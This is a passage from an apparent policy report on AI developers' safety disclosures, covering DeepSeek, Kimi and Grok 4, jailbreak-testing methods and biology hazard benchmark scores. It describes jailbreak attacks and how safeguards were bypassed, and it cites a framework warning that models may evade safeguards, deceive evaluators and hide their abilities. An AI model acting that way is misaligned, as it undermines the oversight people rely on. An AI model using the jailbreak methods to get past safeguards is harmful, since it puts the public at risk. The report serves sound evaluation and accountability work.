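For risk thresholds, the strongest models matter more than the overall share, because a small model from 2022 is unlikely to be near a dangerous level. SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Its review included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which made three of the best-known Chinese models of 2026 (DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2).

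If SemiAnalysis is right, none of these developers has published the grounds for determinations on all three risks, though some may have published a test for one or two of them.

DeepSeek does publish detailed results on how useful its models are. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the larger version of V4 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on different kinds of Chinese writing, including 527 reports, and V4 won about two-thirds of those comparisons.

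In December 2025, the AI policy newsletter Transformer noted in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the system card for V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek release, did not mention any safety evaluations before release. Transformer acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run such tests and kept the results private, and it thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But it objected that an open-weight developer needs to know whether a model crosses a threshold before releasing it, because the developer can't take the weights back. It added that DeepSeek's silence makes it easier for American companies to argue for cutting corners themselves.

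Transformer's reassurance about V3.2 is harder to apply to Kimi K3, a much larger model whose weights Moonshot planned to release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that Kimi K3 came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of autonomous office work. Nobody can therefore assume Kimi K3 is safe merely because Chinese models are well behind the best American ones, although good performance at office work doesn't prove that a model can help make a weapon.

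### What the companies say about private testing

In a public document about how it builds and trains its models, DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests and develops internal systems for managing risk, according to Arab 48. SemiAnalysis would not count this as a disclosure, because it gives no result for a particular model. It is also unclear from the statement whether DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities, since the jailbreak tests in the *Nature* report would be enough to make the statement true.

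Weak evidence suggests that DeepSeek does test its models for dangerous capabilities. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek runs such evaluations before releasing a new model but doesn't disclose them. This claim deserves much less weight than Dan Hendrycks's similar one about Grok 4, because he made his under his own name.

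In December 2024, before R1 came out, DeepSeek also joined sixteen other Chinese companies in signing a public pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Signing suggests that DeepSeek accepted the need for safeguards in principle, but it does not show what the company did with any particular model.

### What Chinese rules require

SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess risk based on a model's capabilities or to publish such an assessment.

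China's rules on humanlike chatbots, which took effect on 15 July 2026, for example, require a platform whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users to submit a security assessment to its local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the rules ban chatbots that cultivate dependency, manipulate children emotionally or romanticise suicide. These harms are real, but the duty to submit an assessment depends on the number of users, so a weak chatbot with a large audience needs one, while a far more capable model that a company releases only as downloadable weights apparently does not.

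The security firm Recorded Future (2025) similarly judged that Chinese regulation as a whole probably slows down only developers making products for the public.

Chinese authorities recognise the dangers that capability thresholds are meant to detect. In September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, prepared under the internet regulator's supervision. According to Arab 48, the framework warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. It also warns that poorly monitored or isolated agents with access to networks and files could take real actions beyond their intended limits. But SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, so a developer could still release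 a model without testing for these dangers.

In October 2025, lawmakers added an article on AI to China's Cybersecurity Law, under which the government will improve risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The provision sets no risk threshold for developers.

China also has no public body that clearly does the job of the British and American testing institutes. Its self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

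Some testing is voluntary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026 and would then issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Private groups can also test a model without its developer's help, as the Beijing organisation Fangcun AI did with a version of DeepSeek V4.1 in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* called this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group.

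## Criticism from researchers at rival laboratories

Some of the first people to object publicly to these releases worked for competing AI companies. They understood how developers test for dangerous abilities, but their employers stood to gain if customers or governments came to distrust xAI or DeepSeek. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how DeepSeek did on an unpublished test about biological weapons, a result that nobody outside Anthropic can check. In July, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI over Grok 4. The main complaint was that a document was missing, which anyone could check.

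### The complaints about Grok 4

Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He complained about the model's safety training, its "companion mode" and the lack of a system card. Zvi reproduced Barak's posts at length in *AI #125*, an issue of his AI newsletter.

The missing model card was the easiest of these criticisms to verify. Barak wrote that xAI had released no information about any safety or dangerous-capability tests, which readers could confirm without relying on a competitor's word. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, also pointed out that Grok 4 had no model card.

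Marks made the same complaint. According to Nolan, he called the release "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. A published finding on whether the model had crossed a risk threshold would have answered much of this.

In another passage, Marks claimed more than he could know. He wrote that other companies "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", and then, "xAI does not." Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* quotes this alongside the denial from Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. The missing card supports only Marks's claim about documentation. Hendrycks was better placed to know whether xAI had run tests, but as an adviser to the company he had his own reason to defend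 it.

Barak was more careful about safety training, writing that it was "unclear" whether xAI had done any. He also wrote that the model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. An outsider can't tell from these answers whether xAI skipped the training or did it badly. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) had said that it trained Grok to refuse to help with highly injurious misuse, but this general statement didn't show what the company had done for Grok 4.

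The answers are also weak evidence about whether the model had reached a capability threshold. Barak did not say how many requests he had tried or whether the advice would have worked.

The companion mode gave paying users animated characters to talk to, including Ani, a virtual girlfriend. Barak wrote that it took the worst existing problems with emotional dependence on chatbots and tried to "amplify them". The instructions for Ani that circulated online support his criticism, since they told it to be extremely jealous and to act as though it were in a codependent relationship with the user. But capability thresholds cover a different kind of harm. A much weaker model could foster emotional dependence, and removing the companions would not reduce Grok 4's knowledge of pathogens.

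Barak raised these issues together because, he argued, everyday safety and the prevention of catastrophes often require "exercising the same muscles": testing for risks, publishing the results, researching safeguards and monitoring the model after release. He thought a company that doesn't practise these now will be badly prepared when the risks are larger. This is plausible, but a company could be careless about chatbot companions and careful about biological weapons, especially if different teams handle them. The companion mode is a reason to want evidence of xAI's weapons testing, but it doesn't show that the testing was poor.

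Some people who worry about catastrophic risk thought the missing card mattered little, because models in 2025 were too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their developers published, and because safety documents often reassure people without reducing any risk. On this view, a company's influence on regulation matters more than its safety documents. The best reply is that even a bad explanation of why a developer considers a model safe is useful, because readers can see which tests the developer ran and how it interpreted them. Without an explanation, readers can't catch the developer's mistakes before a more dangerous model comes along.

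### xAI's response

xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about a system card, but it responded quickly to complaints about Grok 4's behaviour. Marks had noted, for example, that the model looked up Elon Musk's views before giving its own on political subjects. In a statement that Willison recorded on 15 July, xAI acknowledged this and said it had changed the model's instructions. One new line told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI published the new instructions, so outsiders could see what it had changed.

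The company also seems to have strengthened its safeguards that week. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post by an outside tester, describes tests from 10 and 11 July. In a 15 July update, the tester reported that xAI had added basic keyword filters for what appeared to be chemical, biological and self-harm queries, but that the filters stopped none of the methods in the post. A day later, the tester had spoken to a member of xAI's safety staff and could find no further changes.

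Because the safeguards had changed since launch, xAI may have tested a better-protected version for the card it published in August than the one Barak saw in July. The card's near-perfect refusal rates therefore don't prove his complaint wrong.

### The charge of double standards

The obvious reply to Barak and Marks was that other leading companies had also failed to publish on time. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its report weeks later, justifying the delay by saying the first release was experimental.

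At a White House meeting in July 2023, Nolan writes, several leading companies committed to publishing reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. OpenAI's reason fits that wording fairly well, since the company already had reasoning models stronger than GPT-4.1. But that reason lets the developer decide which of its models count as frontier models, and readers can't easily check the decision without a card. Google's reason is weaker because the company presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model, and calling a release experimental doesn't limit the harm people can do with it.

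xAI could not use OpenAI's excuse, because xAI itself described Grok 4 as reaching new state-of-the-art results on difficult benchmarks. It had not joined the 2023 promise, but in Seoul in May 2024 it had signed a commitment to disclose models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments.

Marks acknowledged that Google and OpenAI "have issues" with safety testing, but said both companies at least tested their models before release and documented what they found. That was a fair distinction between the companies' general practices in July, when xAI had published no card for any Grok model. It was less fair to xAI on individual models. OpenAI published no separate card for GPT-4.1, and xAI eventually published one for Grok 4, so xAI's delay turned out to be the same kind of failure as Google's, though longer. Nobody outside xAI could have known this in July, because the company would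 not say whether it would publish a card.

Barak wrote that every other frontier laboratory, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, at least publishes a model card with some evaluations. These companies do not do so for every model, and OpenAI, Barak's own employer, released GPT-4.1 without a card. Al-Sibai's article adds DeepSeek to the list, but in the posts that Zvi reproduces, Barak mentions DeepSeek only to say that R1 is easy to jailbreak and that, unlike Grok, it is open. DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 two months after Barak's comments.

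The double standard gives readers a reason to doubt that the critics' companies would have been as strict with themselves, but it doesn't make the complaint about Grok 4 false. Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, that his criticism was "not about competition", and that he did not want Grok to fail. These statements don't remove his conflict of interest, but the conflict hardly matters to the claim that the card was missing, since anyone could look for the document.

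### Whether the criticism produced the August card

xAI published its card for Grok 4 on 20 August, about five weeks after the criticism. It is tempting to conclude that Barak and Marks shamed the company into publishing, but the timing also fits other explanations.

In its February draft, xAI promised an updated framework within three months. That deadline passed well before Grok 4 came out, but xAI didn't publish the framework until August, along with the model card. Regulators were also asking for more, and in July the European Union had released its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Zvi thought "might have actually useful teeth". If Hendrycks was right that xAI had already run the tests, it may have been planning to publish the results anyway.

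Even if public pressure prompted xAI to write the card, rivals were only one source of it. Journalists, independent developers and anonymous testers were also criticising Grok 4 in the same weeks, and an earlier version had just caused a scandal by praising Hitler. xAI's own account of when and why it began writing the card would be much better evidence than the dates. The case for outside influence is stronger for the July changes to Grok's instructions and filters, because they came within days and addressed the specific behaviour people had complained about.

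Criticism continued after xAI published the documents. About two weeks later, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would do very little to reduce risk and suggested that xAI wasn't thinking seriously about catastrophes. It also called the model card disappointing, though less important. xAI had not replied a week after the post appeared, according to AI Lab Watch. The debate had moved from whether xAI had published anything to the quality of its safety policy, which outsiders could not have judged properly without the documents.

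### Amodei's account of DeepSeek

Amodei's statement about DeepSeek concerns a test result that Anthropic did not publish. Schneider (2025) interviewed him for *ChinaTalk* on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after the release of R1, and asked near the end whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek.

According to the ChinaTalk transcript, Amodei replied that Anthropic's national security tests measure, among other things, whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that isn't on Google or is hard to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating this information. But he added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might become so later that year or the next, and advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously.

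Amodei explained that "worst" referred to the failure of DeepSeek's model to refuse requests. A model with no blocks will give whatever information it has, but he evidently did not think this model had enough to be dangerous yet. Quoting only the first part of his answer makes it sound like a finding that DeepSeek had built a dangerous model.

Amodei's opinion of DeepSeek's model is close to a threshold determination, but he did not say which threshold he had in mind. He could have used Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which require stronger security as models become more capable. Earlier in the interview, he explained that Anthropic was then at the second level under its responsible scaling policy, but he did not say where DeepSeek's model would fall on that scale.

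He also left out most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the test. He did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had used, how many questions it had asked, how other models had scored, or whether experts had checked the answers. He did not specify whether Anthropic had used DeepSeek's official service or its own copy of the model, which could affect the result considerably because only the official service has a filter.

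Barak's comparison also conflicts with Amodei's description. If R1 sometimes needed a jailbreak, as Barak said, it had at least some blocks. DeepSeek's own tests in *Nature* suggest the same. All three accounts could still be accurate, because R1 might have refused many requests on other subjects while answering everything Anthropic asked about pathogens. Anyone with a copy of R1 can test how often it refuses, but can't confirm what Amodei reported without Anthropic's questions.

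Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the questions private. A list of hard-to-find facts about biological weapons would be useful to someone trying to make such a weapon, and developers could train future models on a published test. But neither reason prevents a company from publishing the number of questions, the refusal rates or the name of the model.

Amodei also had a stake in how people saw DeepSeek. In the interview, he called it a new competitor and said he hoped its engineers would come to work in the United States, for Anthropic or another company. Shortly before, he had argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's progress made American limits on selling advanced chips to China even more important. A frightening result about biological weapons would have strengthened that argument.

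Some of what he said went against this interest, however, which makes it more credible. He said that DeepSeek's model did the worst, but he also told Schneider that people were overreacting to DeepSeek, that its models weren't yet dangerous, and that he hoped it would copy Anthropic's safety methods. His statement is reasonable evidence that Anthropic ran a test and that DeepSeek's model refused very little, but not of how capable the model was.

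In the same interview, Amodei said that only "really compelling evidence" of danger might persuade the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, and he urged people who wanted a pause in AI development to produce such evidence. An unpublished result that Anthropic describes in two sentences is unlikely to persuade a rival government, even if the description is honest.

### Researchers criticising their own companies

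By September 2026, some of the people making such warnings included their own employer in them. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, who by then led a team at the company, posted in response that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

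These statements are hard to explain as attempts to win customers from a competitor, since they reflect badly on Anthropic too. They also make it more plausible that Marks's criticism of xAI a year earlier came from real concern about the technology. But Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement about future systems, and he did not claim that any particular model had crossed a threshold.

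## Jailbreak tests by security firms

Security firms quantified the complaint that R1 and Grok 4 refused too little. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Cisco reported that the model had complied with all 50 harmful requests in its test. Five days after xAI released Grok 4, SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) gave the model a safety score of 0.42%. Both firms sell protection against the failures they reported, but they disclosed enough about their methods for readers to see roughly what the tests measured, which was how well the models refused rather than whether they had dangerous knowledge.

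### How a jailbreak test works

Testers start with a set of harmful requests. They apply an attack, which rewords each request or builds a conversation around it to make the model less likely to refuse. A grader (usually another AI model or a simple program, sometimes a person) decides whether each response counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of successes.

Many testers take their requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 510 test requests, 400 of them text-only, that most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil. The researchers based the requests on a summary of four AI companies' usage policies, and removed or changed requests that many people would have good reasons to make. The subjects include cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, copyright, drugs, and chemical and biological weapons.

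Testers usually report "attack success rate" as the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, not the share of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts can affect this figure. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. One published comparison gave one method 392 attempts at each request and its rival only one.

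Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each without any jailbreak. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, very high. For 83% of the requests, their grader counted at least one of the 50 responses as a success.

The choice of grader can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a translation-based attack on three open-weight models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when another AI model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. One of the three models had often just translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps a criminal carry it out.

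A grader can also make two equally safe models look different. Suppose it counts a share *t* of successful jailbreaks and a share *f* of failed ones as successes. If the true success rate is *a*, the reported rate averages *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes a different mix of mistakes on each. Researchers who compare graders therefore separately track how often failures are counted as successes, as in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026).

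### Tests of DeepSeek R1

Cisco ran its test with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and published the results on 31 January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each. It set the temperature to 0, which makes results easier to reproduce. It used software to detect refusals and had people check the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50. R1 gave what Cisco called an "affirmative answer" to every request.

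Cisco ran the same test on five other models, which ITPro lists as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack worked on 26% of requests for o1-preview and 36% for Claude, according to Capacity, and on 96% for Llama, according to Futurism. Readers who commented under Cisco's post noticed that GPT-4o had not done much better than R1.

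The attack worked on all 50 requests to R1, but it could still fail on others. If it would work on a share *p* of HarmBench requests in general, the chance of 50 successes in a row is *p*^50, which drops below 2.5% when *p* is less than about 0.93. The exact 95% confidence interval for R1 therefore runs from about 93% to 100%. For o1-preview, 26% means 13 successes in 50, with an interval of roughly 15% to 40%. R1 was clearly easier to jailbreak than o1-preview in this test. The attack failed on only two requests to Llama, which is too small a difference to rank it against R1.

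The 93% lower limit applies only to requests like those in the sample, made using the same attack. Cisco wrote that its sample covered six categories of harm. If there were about eight requests in each, eight successes out of eight would give a lower limit of only 63% for each category. The test gives no estimate for requests unlike those in HarmBench, such as a series of detailed questions about how to fix a failing virology experiment.

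Cisco did not say whether it tested R1 through DeepSeek's service, which has a filter, or on a copy without one. It probably used a copy, since the filter stopped most jailbreaks in DeepSeek's later tests. Cisco's jailbreak may not have been necessary for most of the requests, because in those tests R1 without the filter did badly on HarmBench even without a jailbreak.

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Its test can't establish this because it compared finished models rather than training methods. Llama did almost as badly without DeepSeek's methods, while o1-preview, which also reasons before it answers, did much better. DeepSeek may have put less effort into training its model to refuse harmful requests, as one reader suggested in a comment on the post.

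In the same month, Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) found much lower success rates for R1. The firm's attacks produced harmful content in 45% of attempts, insecure code in 78%, and what it called CBRN content in 13%. CBRN normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but Enkrypt AI's test covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The firm did not disclose how many requests it used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

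The same results can sound more or less alarming depending on the comparison. Enkrypt AI (2025) led its press release with the claim that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to generate harmful content. With R1 at 45%, this implies a rate of about 4% for o1. But it also found that R1 was only 2.5 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o, and about as biased as both OpenAI models. It rated R1's CBRN risk "high" at 13% and its toxicity "high" at less than 7%, without giving a cut-off for either. xAI also gave no cut-off when it rated Grok 4 "low risk".

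The 13% figure is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that nothing stopped DeepSeek's model from giving information about biological weapons. Anthropic may have asked different questions or counted the answers differently. The only CBRN example Enkrypt AI published is a question about how a chemical weapon damages DNA, which is closer to textbook biochemistry than to the hard-to-find information Amodei described.

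Other testers also found R1 easy to jailbreak. HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* reports failure rates of 91% for jailbreaks and 93% for malware in a test by the security firm AppSOC. Futurism mentions a similar finding by another firm, Adversa AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later ran jailbreak tests on DeepSeek models. The firms agree that R1's safeguards were weak, but reported rates for the same model range from 13% to 100%, so a single percentage means little without the requests, attack and grader used to produce it.

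### Tests of Grok 4

SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4, first with no system prompt and then with two prompts written for a finance chatbot. One was a short set of instructions like those an ordinary software company might use, and SplxAI's "prompt hardening" tool produced the other. Higher scores are better.

| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
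|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 33.78% | 18.04% | 0% |
| Grok 4, none | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0% |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74% | 98.81% | 86.18% |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60% | 100% | 98.20% |

Without a system prompt, Grok 4 did far worse than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o also failed most of the safety scenarios. The zeros for business alignment mean little, since neither model had been given any information about a business. SplxAI did not test GPT-4o with either system prompt, so its results don't show whether Grok 4 would still have done worse with one.

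The high scores also call for caution. A model told to act as a finance assistant may refuse a question about explosives because it is off topic. The hardening tool also rewrites the prompt and retests the model until it resists the original attacks. The 100% safety score therefore shows that Grok 4 could resist attacks that SplxAI had already used to improve the prompt, but an attacker with a new method might succeed.

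The relevant row of the table depends on who is using the model. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* notes that SplxAI published its findings on the day xAI announced that Grok would be available to the US government. An agency that builds a chatbot can write a careful system prompt that its users will have to get past. But someone who buys direct access can leave the system prompt blank, and the model will then run without instructions unless xAI adds its own.

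NeuralTrust, another security firm, also tested Grok 4 through direct access with no system prompt. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) reports manual tests between 9 and 11 July that combined two known ways of leading a model towards a harmful answer over several harmless-looking messages. The attack succeeded in 67% of attempts to get instructions for a petrol bomb, 50% for an illegal drug and 30% for a toxin. Of the three, only the toxin comes close to the harms that capability thresholds cover.

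According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*, NeuralTrust's first prompts were too direct and triggered Grok 4's safeguards. The firm counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave step-by-step instructions for the chosen goal, which is a stricter test than whether it refused. But Pignati did not give the number of attempts. A rate of 67% could mean two successes in three attempts, which would have an exact 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99%.

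In a later revision of the post, Pignati compared these rates with 10% for a "hardened" GPT-4o. The comparison is not fair, because Grok 4 was tested without a system prompt. He also wrote that the attacks work when a system prompt is present, but the Grok 4 tests didn't check this.

A third firm, Holistic AI, reached a similar conclusion about Grok 4 that month from a small test of 100 prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

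### Why xAI's own figures were so much better

In its August model card, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered between 0% and 1% of harmful requests under jailbreaks. Outsiders had found the model easy to jailbreak a month earlier, which does not necessarily contradict xAI's result.

The system prompt probably explains most of the difference. xAI put its refusal policy there, along with a warning about jailbreaks, and found that the warning greatly reduced the success of attacks. SplxAI's results fit this explanation, since even a basic system prompt raised Grok 4's safety score from almost nothing to 98.81%. The low scores that made headlines came from tests without a system prompt, and xAI's model card gives no figures for that setup.

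xAI had also changed its safeguards in the meantime. The SplxAI and NeuralTrust tests ended by 14 July, and an independent tester noticed new keyword filters on 15 July. By August, xAI was using AI models to filter out requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse. It did not specify whether these filters were on when it measured the answer rates. If they were, some of the requests may never have reached Grok 4.

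xAI and the security firms also used different requests and attacks. xAI wrote its own requests, which showed a clear intention to commit serious crimes, making them relatively easy to recognise. It placed the jailbreak in either the user's message or the system prompt, and described its warning as effective against "common" strategies. NeuralTrust never made an openly harmful request and spread its attack over several messages. Nothing in the card suggests that xAI tried an attack like this, so the near-zero rates don't show that NeuralTrust's attack would have failed in August. SplxAI's scenarios included attempts to extract private data or hijack the model's instructions, which xAI measured separately.

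The testers also defined success differently. xAI used another AI model to judge whether Grok 4 had correctly refused, SplxAI applied its own scoring rules, and NeuralTrust looked for step-by-step instructions. To find out how much the safeguards had improved, someone would have to repeat the July attacks on the August version with the same grader.

Even with an answer rate of 1%, an attacker who keeps trying could get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one answer 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer that monitors its users might notice someone asking for the same weapon 100 times. But an average over many requests doesn't show what a persistent attacker could get.

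### From failed safeguards to dangerous capabilities

Jailbreak tests are most convincing as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". A single real jailbreak disproves the claim that a model will never comply with a certain request, however the testers calculate their percentages. The firms showed that people could get past the safeguards on R1, and on Grok 4 when it had no system prompt. It would take much more evidence to show that either model had reached a dangerous-capability threshold.

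The jailbreak tests don't show whether the models' answers were correct. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it failed. For example, a request for spyware can count as a success when the code doesn't work. They chose this rule to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its ability. The rule is sensible for comparing safeguards, but under it a high attack success rate is not evidence of ability.

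A very weak model can have a very high attack success rate. Vicuna, a small open-weight model from 2023, gave successful answers to all 50 requests under one persuasion attack in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, even with the grader that looked for specific and convincing answers. Vicuna looks as dangerous as R1 on this measure alone, although it is far less capable. A convincing answer can also be wrong, and the AI models that grade these tests may lack the knowledge to detect the error.

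A model gives a criminal little uplift by complying with a request that a search engine could have answered. Mazeika and colleagues took 20 requests each from two older test sets and spent ten minutes searching Google for answers. They found them for 55% of the requests in one set and 50% in the other. They found none for a sample of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which include specific background material. Only a quarter of HarmBench's text requests are contextual, and half are modelled on older sets, including one of the two in the search experiment.

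Many of the requests also have nothing to do with mass harm. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted material, and others concern harassment or misinformation. In another test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests labeled harmful that did not violate the companies' rules under any reasonable reading, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. To measure dangerous ability, a tester would choose requests that matter for an attack, remove the model's refusals, have experts check the answers, and compare them with what people could achieve without the model. None of the firms reported doing this for R1 or Grok 4.

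Weak refusals still matter a great deal once a model is capable enough. xAI relied on safeguards to limit the risk from Grok 4's strong knowledge of biology, so a reliable way around them would undermine xAI's "low risk" verdict, even if the model's knowledge were unchanged. The most useful jailbreak test of Grok 4 would have used difficult biology requests with all of xAI's filters on, and had a biologist grade the answers.

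Refusals offer much less protection for R1, because anyone with a copy and some technical skill can train them away, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. Chouldechova and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis because testing them requires a different setup. Cisco's result still matters to a company that wants to build a product on R1, and to parents whose children might use it. But even if R1 had refused all 50 requests, a determined group with its own copy could have gotten almost the same help.

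## Scores on public tests of hazardous knowledge

A hazardous-knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions on knowledge useful for weapons or attacks. Testers score a model's answers against an answer key to measure how often they are right, whereas a jailbreak test can show only that the model will answer a dangerous question. xAI, now SpaceXAI, has published Grok's scores on four such benchmarks in biology. Grok 4.5 did far better than working virologists on the virology benchmark, yet SpaceXAI called its knowledge "sub-threshold" without publishing the score that would cross the threshold.

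### What the tests ask

The broadest of the four is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each has four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25%. The team began with accounts of how an attack might unfold. In biology, these go from choosing an agent to designing, building, testing and releasing it. Academics and consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

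Li and colleagues left out sensitive information because a public list of dangerous facts would help attackers. The questions cover knowledge that leads to those facts, is closely related to them or forms part of them, which is why the test is called a proxy. They add that an unskilled person could find most of the material on building an agent by searching online. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model provides much beyond what a search engine does.

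The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more practical. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built it to measure whether a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning models in science, reports that the test has 322 questions that combine text and images. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones.

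This scoring makes the percentages look low. Someone who guesses true or false for each of five statements gets the whole question right about 3% of the time. If mistakes are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly gets about 22% of questions right, and someone who judges 92% correctly gets about 65%. A threefold gap in VCT scores can therefore come from a much smaller gap in accuracy on individual statements.

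Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts setting baselines of this kind had not seen the question before, had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it, and could use anything except language models and colleagues. People in a real laboratory have more time and can ask colleagues, so the baseline probably understates what trained people can solve.

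The other two tests deal with laboratory methods more generally. BioLP-Bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, tests whether a model can find mistakes in biological protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. xAI reports that human experts score 38.4% on it.

LAB-Bench covers everyday research skills, such as planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA. For its protocol questions, the builders changed or removed a step in a published protocol, and the model must choose the change that would fix the experiment. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a Meta model, counts 82 of these questions. In the first version of its Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI noted that LAB-Bench has no content specific to weapons and treated a high score as a reason for further review. Some comparisons with human performance are also uncertain. *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces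 a harder successor, reports that models have passed the human level on the DNA-cloning questions, but repeats the original builders' warnings about how they measured that level.

### Scores for Grok and DeepSeek

xAI ran three of the tests on Grok 4 with its safeguards off. It tested the model both through its API, the interface that software developers use, and in the version on its website. It later dropped BioLP-Bench and added LAB-Bench.

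| Who or what took the test | VCT | BioLP-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | LAB-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22.1% | 38.4% | – | – | – |
| o3 | 43.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 4, API | 60% | 47% | 87% | 83% | – |
| Grok 4, web | 71% | 44% | 88% | 85% | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | – | 90.9% | 87.3% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | – | 90.0% | 85.3% | 80.7% |

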